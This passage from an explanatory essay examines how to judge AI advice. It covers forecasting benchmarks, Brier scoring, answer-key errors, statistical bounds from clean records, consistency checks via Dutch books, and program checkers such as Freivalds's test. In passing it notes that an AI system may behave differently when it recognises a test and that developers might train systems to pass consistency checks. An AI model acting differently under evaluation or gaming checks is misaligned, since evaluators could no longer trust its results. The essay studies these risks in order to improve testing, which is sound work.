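The alternative is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. No training text contains next quarter's oil price, so a model cannot have memorised it, and nobody can leak the answer because it doesn't exist yet. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, gives this as a reason for FutureEval, its ongoing test of AI forecasters.

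This protection covers only outcomes that are still open when the system answers. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasting companies give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun them on past questions. This is a quick way to improve a system, but the resulting record can be trusted only as far as one can be sure that the underlying model never learned what happened next. Waiting for new outcomes avoids this problem, but developers may have replaced the model by the time the answers arrive.

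### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70 percent is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so a tester needs a way to score probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences between the two:

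Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right, is a separate property. To measure it, the tester groups forecasts made with similar confidence and counts how many of the predicted events in each group happened.

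In the following invented example, three systems forecast the same 20 events. Eight of the first ten happen, and two of the last ten.

| System | Forecast for the first ten | Forecast for the last ten | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Measured | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

For the measured system, each of the eight events that happened in the first group adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the two that did not adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.6 over ten forecasts, an average of 0.16, and the second group has the same average. The timid system is also perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless because they do not separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. The overconfident system does separate them, and it scores worse than the measured one only because it overstates its confidence.

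The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport what she believes. If an event has a chance p of happening and she states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right is uncertainty she can't remove. The first is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. For the overconfident system, it is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the difference between 0.20 and 0.16.

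### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

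In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The institute's later report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026. By July 2026 the institute thought the gap had probably closed. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

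ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the index runs from 0 (maximally wrong) to 100 (perfect), and an uninformed guess scores 50. It is calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after adjusting for question difficulty. In August 2026, Cassi's system had an index of 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters had 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data.

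This comparison uses little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The newest AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

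Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so sooner or later one will beat the human mark by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the worry is sound. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled.

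Dominus also compares the forecasters with a simpler baseline than the superforecasters, the market price. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on the dollar amounts to a forecast of 36 percent, and anyone can get a respectable score by repeating it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this baseline. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

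FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus pools the ten best bots into one team, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares it with a team of professionals. When an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

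so that zero is a tie and a negative score favours the humans. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means that they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In summer 2026 they averaged −0.26, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Taken one by one, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

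On 5 September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month competition with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times article, however, the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

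These results put the best AI forecasters about level with the best human ones on questions that resolve within months. That is a real track record, and the systems could not have memorised the answers. But it belongs to particular systems, so a user can't take it as evidence about the chatbot on her phone. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08. Most of the leading entries are also specialised products built around a general model, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

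### When the answer key is wrong

Sealed questions can contain errors that make the scores wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. Few tests are better placed to have a correct answer key, since expert mathematicians wrote the problems and a program can check the answers.

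OpenAI found two faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions to at least 59.4 percent of these problems, or about one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could get credit for remembering a solution.

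How much harm a faulty key does depends on whether its errors are independent of the system's. Suppose a key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the system is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the system agrees with the key on

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86 percent

of the questions, and the tester slightly underrates it. But suppose the author of the key and the model both learned from the same mistaken textbook, so that the system gives the wrong answer wherever the key does. Then they agree on 95 percent, and the tester overrates it. The system is equally accurate in both cases.

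The second fault is also much harder to find. Testers look into a question when a good system gets it "wrong", but they have no reason to look when the system and the key agree on a wrong answer. OpenAI's audit examined problems that AI systems had repeatedly failed, so it was unlikely to find cases where faulty tests had let bad solutions through.

A tester can use an AI system to flag suspicious questions, provided that somebody settles them by other means, such as working through a proof. If she instead changes the answer key because the system disagrees with it, she is fitting the key to the system it is supposed to check. She should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree.

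This is less of a problem for forecasts, because the outcome shows whether they were right. Someone still has to word each question so that everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 30 of the 327 questions had to be thrown out.

### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose the key is perfect and the system has answered every question correctly. It could still have a failure rate above zero and have been lucky. If it fails on a proportion p of questions, and each question is an independent trial, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is

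(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants to know how large p could be before this clean record would be a surprise. By the usual convention, a surprise is something with less than a 5 percent chance, so she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. This gives np ≈ 3, or

**p ≈ 3/n**

After n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 3 percent after a hundred correct answers and 0.3 percent after a thousand. A single failure among the n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

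Roxanne's ten matches with the dipstick look less impressive by this rule. They practically rule out a gauge that gives random readings. But a gauge that is wrong one day in four would match ten times in a row nearly 6 percent of the time, so she can't yet rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

In 1993 two papers on software safety applied this to systems that must almost never fail. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers programs such as those that control aircraft, where the permitted rate may be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Any failure during testing would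 require a repair, and testing would then have to start again because the repaired program is a new program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. A simple version of their argument starts with a tester who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n successes, her probability that the next n trials will also all succeed is

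(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is close to one half for any large n. So after a thousand correct answers in a row, the chance of another thousand is only about even. To be confident about a long future, she needs a much longer past, or strong evidence of some other kind. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar programs, and thought that none of them came close to supporting rates as low as one in a billion.

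Most advice does not need to be extremely reliable. A person choosing a recipe or a laptop can accept an adviser that is wrong 3 percent of the time, and a hundred test questions are enough to establish that. If a hospital will accept at most one dangerous answer in 10,000 about how drugs interact, it needs to test the system on 30,000 questions with known answers and get no dangerous answers. Even a system that exactly met the hospital's limit would give three dangerous answers on average in such a test, and would pass only about one time in twenty.

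The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the questions people will ask, and both assumptions can easily be false. Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT count as roughly one independent trial, so a thousand such trials would take 300,000 hours of conversation.

Forecasts on related questions can all be wrong for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though their methods work well in other fields. If one mistaken habit caused all those errors, testing a system on a hundred questions about AI would reveal little more than testing it on a handful. A system with an excellent general record could still give poor advice about AI.

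### Right for bad reasons

Critics object that a track record shows how often a system was right but not how it reached its answers. Suppose 97 percent of a bank's borrowers repay their loans. A system that approves every application will be right 97 percent of the time without reading any of them. Its record will stay good until a recession, when it will fail as the bank most needs advice.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a general version of this objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that language models continue text according to statistical patterns and do not form beliefs about the world or keep track of what is true. When a model and a person give the same answer, the agreement hides the very different ways they produced it. In one of their examples, someone says "say that again and see what happens". A person who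 is present hears the threat in the speaker's voice, while a model reading a transcript may take the words as neutral.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue mainly from how the models generate text. They hold that a model's answers are grounded only when the patterns in its text happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains it. The forecasting results count against this strongest form of their argument, because a forecaster that matches the best humans over hundreds of unsettled questions is not doing so by coincidence. Many of these systems do search for current news, which is an outside constraint, but they still have to work out what the news implies. The weaker claim, that the process differs from a human one, may well be true, but a user can accept it and still take the advice.

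The loan example is harder to dismiss, and something like it happened on ForecastBench. The organisers ran their own baseline models twice on identical market questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that the models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 50, and repeating the market price would have scored about 71. Nearly all of the models' apparent skill came from the market, and they would be close to useless on a question that has no market. Someone who saw only the 68.1 might have concluded that they were decent forecasters.

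A track record exposed this fault as well. Checking answers can separate good reasons from bad ones as long as the test includes cases where the two lead to different answers. The ForecastBench organisers created such cases by removing the price. A bank could do so by testing its system on applications from the last recession, or on a set in which half the borrowers defaulted. So a tester who wants to know whether a record will last has to guess which shortcuts the system might take and choose questions on which those shortcuts fail.

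She may not think of all of them. Advice, for example, often depends on a conditional forecast, such as how a patient will do if they have the operation. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A record on ordinary questions would not have shown this. Some of the advice people want can never be checked against an answer key. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

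## The view that consistency can be tested without knowing the answers

A tester can catch an AI system contradicting itself even when the right answer isn't known yet, as with a forecast about 2040, or never will be, as with which career would have suited a person better. Suppose the system gives a party a 60 percent chance of winning an election and, in a separate conversation, a 50 percent chance of not winning. The two figures should add up to 100 percent, so the tester knows years before the vote that at least one of them is wrong.

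A system can fail this kind of test, so the test is not one of Titelbaum's no-lose investigations. It is also quick. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) published 3,000 checks on events that will be settled in 2028. A system can take them today, but its track record on those events would not be complete until 2028.

### Betting against an inconsistent system

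The usual way to measure incoherence is to treat probabilities as prices. Someone who gives rain a 60 percent chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose a system gives 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 50 percent to a dry day, and a bettor sells it a ticket on each outcome at those prices. The system pays $1.10 for the two tickets and collects $1 whether or not it rains, so it is certain to lose 10 cents.

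| The system's gain or loss | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Dry ticket, bought for 50 cents | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| Both together | −10 cents | −10 cents |

The system has paid $1.10 for a pair of tickets that will pay exactly $1, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that is certain to lose is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities had added up to 90 percent, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the system and made the same profit.

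In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Coherent here means that a single probability distribution could have produced all the figures. The easy half of the proof starts from prices that all come from one distribution. Every ticket then costs exactly its average value under that distribution, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and cannot lose in every case. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that, because of the other half, a system that passes this test cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same answers.

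*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as something that either exists or doesn't, because a bettor who can win a cent for certain can multiply her stakes and win a million dollars. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compares systems by limiting the total stake to one dollar and calculating the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. In the rain example she splits the dollar evenly and makes 5 cents.

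They show that this profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The nearest coherent pair is 55 and 45 percent, which moves each figure by 5 points. The true chances of rain and a dry day are coherent, so at least one of the system's figures must be wrong by 5 points or more. The tester can establish this without a weather forecast.

### Writing the questions

Paleka and colleagues use ten logical relations between forecasts. The table shows four of them, along with a test that adds an irrelevant detail to the question. A and B are any two events.

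| Check | Questions | What a coherent system must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | The two add up to 100 percent |
| Conjunction | A; B; both | "Both" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least A + B − 100 percent |
| Conditional probability | A; B if A happens; both | A × (B if A happens) = both |
| Rewording | A in two wordings | The same probability |
| Irrelevant detail | A with and without the detail | The same probability |

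For instance, a system might give a 40 percent chance that interest rates fall, and a 50 percent chance that house prices rise if rates fall. To be consistent, it must then give a 20 percent chance that both happen.

The tester has to ask each question in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about overlapping ranges for a stock's return on the next trading day. The model's answers contradicted each other when they asked the questions one at a time, but the contradictions almost disappeared when they put all 14 in the same prompt. People seeking advice rarely ask every related question at once, so the separate answers are closer to what they would get.

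A tester who doesn't know the answers still has to get the logic right. If her "not A" has a slightly later deadline than her A, a sound system can fail the test. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by dividing all possible returns into four ranges and defining every event in terms of those ranges. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the combined questions and used a second model query to reject faulty ones. That is faster, but a mistake that the second query misses can distort the results as much as a wrong answer key would.

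### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A consistency score would be most useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using questions that had already been settled, 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles. They built 500 sets of related questions from these for each consistency check, and ran forecasters based on eight language models. A forecaster failed a set if its answers were at least as contradictory as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110 percent.

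OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58 percent of the negation checks built from platform questions, 56 percent of the rewording checks and 24 percent of the conjunction checks. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, which measure error in probability forecasts. The correlation was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none).

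Correlations with the Brier scores varied widely between the individual checks. The conditional-probability check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that did better on negation tended to forecast slightly worse. For comparison, error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The overall consistency score may therefore have largely reflected that stronger models do better at most things, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the relation.

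Results on newer models are somewhat stronger. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents on the dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, so large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy. The questions also covered only stock returns.

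They also gave GPT-OSS-120B short notes from an imaginary user. Incoherence rose when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning, feeling optimistic about the stock, or "My phone battery is at 70%". Some notes increased it about tenfold. In one of the worst, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Pulling the estimates for both an event and its opposite towards 70 percent would produce contradictions, because the two must add up to 100 percent. The results are also evidence about whether the model responds to reasons, since a battery level is no reason to expect a stock to rise.

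Peter Potash used harder questions on models from autumn 2026. In one example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the factory closes, the chance that one paper is careful, and the chance of closure if that paper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

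0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The paper has a 25.8 percent chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4 percent if the paper is careful and 37.4 percent if it is careless. The average of these two chances of closure, weighted by how likely the paper is to be careful or careless, must equal the chance of closure that the model gives when asked directly.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own weighted averages by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions on some questions, and these remained when Potash reworded the questions. Asking the same question again and averaging the answers would not remove these contradictions.

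Within each of the seven models, answers with large contradictions were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small ones. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates of the same quantity that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But it is the most useful result for an advice-seeker, because she can look for contradictions in the answers around her own question and treat any she finds as a warning.

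Simple consistency checks are less useful for judging strong models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes consistently, and in Potash's test nearly every model's probabilities for a set of alternatives added up to about 1. Passing a check that good and bad systems both pass is little better evidence of sound reasoning than a system's own claim to be sound.

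### Choices that fit together

Advice depends on preferences as well as probabilities, and preferences can also contradict each other. A system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a small fee for each exchange and could end up with its original item and less money. Economists call this a money pump.

A tester can find such contradictions in ordinary purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a system spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. It could have bought four apples and two loaves for $8, so it apparently prefers the basket it chose. The next week the prices swap, and the system spends $10 on four apples and two loaves, even though the first basket now costs $8. If the system prefers more food to less, no stable set of preferences can explain both purchases.

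The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices of this kind are consistent exactly when they can all be explained by a single utility function, which scores how much the chooser values each basket. His efficiency index measures how close a chooser comes to full consistency. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and the shopper above scores 0.8 because each week the basket it passed over cost 80 percent of what it spent.

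According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 for consistency on tasks involving risk, delay, sharing and food, which was better than human subjects in comparable experiments. These tests offered only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets. Paleka and colleagues note that the same model had failed simple negation checks on forecasts, so a model that makes consistent purchases may still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews also cites a finding that models made substantially less consistent choices when told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert, which matters because people often begin a request for advice this way.

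In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) break economic rationality into many small abilities, taken from the literature on rational choice, and record which ones depend on others. They tested 14 language models and designed a report card that users can adapt with their own marking scheme. This suits advice better than a single score, because someone choosing a pension can check how a model handles risk and ignore how it bids in auctions.

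*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines models' preferences beyond purchases, including their political values and their willingness to accept correction. It concludes that language models have coherent values that do not merely reflect biases in their training data. In Andrews's summary, larger models mostly meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk but sometimes have unappealing goals. Passing Afriat's test shows only that some utility function fits a system's choices, so a system that passes may consistently give advice that serves values its user would reject.

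### A certificate for one recommendation

Most people are more interested in a single recommendation than in a model's general consistency. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for recommendations that have no known right answer. It applies to choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The tester notes the model's recommendation and then tries to change it in four ways.

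| Tier | What the tester varies | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; she repeats the question | The same question ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Wording or order, without changing the decision | "Which is worse, a tablet or a laptop?" | No warrant |
| 2 | The situation, made more specific | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | The situation, made broader or moved to a related one | High-school students | Basic warrant |

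The category depends on the lowest tier at which the recommendation changes, and a recommendation that stays the same under every variation gets strong warrant. A change at tier 2 isn't necessarily a mistake, because engineering students may need laptops for their software. After such a change, the user needs to find out which case applies to her before she acts. Ordinary consistency checks have no equivalent result, because they count every forbidden change as a fault.

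Vardi and Sedoc built certificates for seven models on 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got no warrant on 25 questions, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B got none on 81. They also compared the categories with the models' stated confidence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 Mini were both 100 percent confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their recommendation at tiers 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45 percent confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its recommendation passed all four tiers.

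To validate the certificate, human raters first checked whether the variations were what they were supposed to be, and most agreed that they were for 23 of the 24 they saw. Experts then assigned or reviewed the expected categories for 40 further questions. The certificates followed the experts' order for five of six models, but matched the exact category only 30 to 60 percent of the time. Finally, about 21 people answered each of the original 100 questions. They agreed more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant, with significant correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the seven models. Tier 3 added little to the prediction of human agreement.

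All this supports using the certificate to measure how widely a recommendation holds. It gives less reason to act on the recommendation, because people can agree on something false or disagree about something that has a clear answer. For example, the human answers split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same energy. Vardi and Sedoc also warn that a "stubborn" model could get strong warrant for everything. Such a model could pass every tier by always favouring the more expensive product, for instance.

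### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example than the stubborn model. Their forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, whichever events the tester asks about.

A wide range of checks does catch some simple strategies that would pass a narrower set. Paleka and colleagues note that a system that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails the conditional-probability check, because its answers for A and for B given A imply a 25 percent chance of both, and it has answered 50. No number of extra checks would catch the stock enthusiast, whose answers all agree with one possible world, so only evidence about the actual world can count against those answers.

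Good models also make errors that are consistent with their other answers. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own weighted averages by 0.08 on the scale he used and from the truth by 0.34. For probabilities near one half, those gaps are about 2 and 8 percentage points. Some of the larger gap arose because the model had to guess what number a word like "usually" stood for, but a consistency check would have missed most of that gap whatever its cause.

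Removing a contradiction can also improve accuracy only slightly. The system that gave 60 percent to rain and 50 percent to a dry day could become consistent by changing its answers to 55 and 45. The sum of the two squared errors would then fall from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry. If it rains, though, the forecast of rain is less accurate than before. And if the chance of rain was really 10 percent, the repaired answers are still badly wrong.

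### Training a system to pass

So far, more consistent systems have tended to be more accurate, but that could change if developers trained systems to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until the bets against them were no longer profitable. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately.

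In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs to a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Moving its answers to the nearest logically consistent set removed every contradiction and improved its Brier score by 2.8 percent. Having a language model reconcile the answers without special training also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4 percent worse. The best repair used a small model that was trained for both accuracy and consistency and given the forecaster's written reasoning. It improved the score by 9.3 percent and removed more than four fifths of the inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent. So most of the gain came from reconsidering the grounds for each forecast, which adjusting the numbers alone cannot do.

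Improving a model's accuracy seems to improve its consistency more reliably than the reverse. Andrews cites work in which researchers trained a model on how events turned out, without rewarding consistency, and its forecasts also became more consistent.

Suppose 90 percent of sound systems pass a consistency test and 30 percent of unsound ones do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If developers train every system on such tests and 85 percent of the unsound ones learn to pass, the ratio drops to about 1.06. A tester should therefore find out whether a system's developer used consistency as a training target and, if so, write new kinds of checks.

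### Good advisers who contradict themselves

People often make incoherent probability judgments. For instance, they may judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Yet people get good advice from doctors and lawyers who would fail the tests above.

A doctor might give a patient a 90 percent chance of recovering and, a week later, a 15 percent chance of not recovering. Those answers add up to 105 percent, so a bettor who sold her bets on both outcomes at those odds would be sure to make 5 cents per dollar of payout. A colleague who answers 50 percent to both questions is consistent, so the bettor couldn't exploit him this way. But if 90 percent of such patients recover, the doctor's Brier score will average about 0.09 and the colleague's 0.25, where lower is better. Rejecting advisers for every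 contradiction would therefore mean keeping the less accurate one.

Failing the test proves that at least one answer is wrong, and the size of the guaranteed profit sets a minimum for the largest error. That minimum is 2.5 percentage points for the doctor, which would rarely affect a decision, but it averaged 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, which often would. The failure does not show which answer to drop. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly in Potash's test, its weighted average was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

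Passing a consistency test shows that the system's answers to the tester's questions do not contradict each other. It is also some evidence of accuracy, if many inaccurate systems fail the test and developers have not trained the system to pass it. That evidence depends on studies that compared consistency with known outcomes, so a tester without an answer key is still relying on the answers used in those studies.

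## The view that each answer should be checked instead of the system

Users can check some answers one at a time, without an answer key or evidence about how the system did on other questions. Suppose a couple asks an AI system to seat 120 wedding guests at twelve tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. Finding a plan may be very hard if there are many quarrels, but checking one is easy. The couple check that everyone has a seat and that each pair on their list of quarrels is at different tables. If the plan passes, it works, even if the system reached it by bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

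On this view, a person should check each answer instead of asking whether the system is sound. She should accept an answer only if it comes with what computer scientists call a certificate, which is something that a simple, trusted procedure can verify. This is the most direct way to avoid circularity, because no part of the check relies on the system.

The seating plan is its own certificate, but other answers need a separate one. Suppose a system claims that 6 is the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. It can supply the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 as a certificate. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The user only needs to check that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct.

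### Program checkers

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave this idea a general form. Their checker receives a program and one input, and it may also run the program on other inputs of its choice. It must meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts.
- If the program is wrong on this input, the checker almost certainly rejects.

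If a program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the answer. The user decides how certain "almost certainly" has to be, and the checker takes longer to provide more certainty. The second condition covers every possible program, including one written to deceive the checker. The checker's own work must also take less time than solving the problem, so it cannot repeat the whole calculation and perhaps the same mistake.

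A Grantome summary of an American research grant describes program checking as a compromise between two older methods. Proving that a program is correct on all inputs is hard, and testing it on a sample of inputs gives no mathematical guarantee. A checker gives a guarantee, but only about the output it checks.

### Checking a product without multiplying

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a system claims that the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

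The tester doesn't work out the product. She tosses a coin for each column to get a random list r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and multiplying A by that gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93). If C were the true product, multiplying it by r would give the same result, but it gives (41, 94). She has caught the error. There are four lists she might have drawn:

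| Random list r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The wrong product survives in two cases out of four, and no wrong product of any size can do better than that. To see why, let D be the difference between the claimed product and the true one. If the claim is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row. In the row that contains d, the result is

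d × (the matching entry of r) + (a sum that depends on the other entries of r)

Changing the matching entry from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, whatever the other coin tosses gave. The total can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, and the coin toss gives that value half the time. So a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

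The standard method of multiplying two matrices, each with a thousand rows and columns, takes a billion multiplications. A round of the test takes at most three million, so twenty rounds take at most 60 million.

A correct product always passes, so twenty passes multiply the odds that a product is correct by at least 1,048,576. If a system gets only one product in a thousand right, the odds that a given answer is correct start at 1 to 999 and rise above 1,000 to 1 after twenty passes. A track record would need about three million correct answers in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system errs less than once in a million questions, and it would not help the user identify the correct answers from a system that usually errs.

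The guarantee holds only if the system can't predict the coin tosses. If it could predict that the tester would use (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column and pass every time. So the tester has to draw her random numbers herself, after the system has committed to its answer.

### What a proof assistant checks

Few questions have a test as convenient as Freivalds's. But any mathematical theorem can come with a certificate, in the form of a proof written in enough detail for a machine to check. People write these proofs with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program with its own formal language for definitions, statements and proofs.

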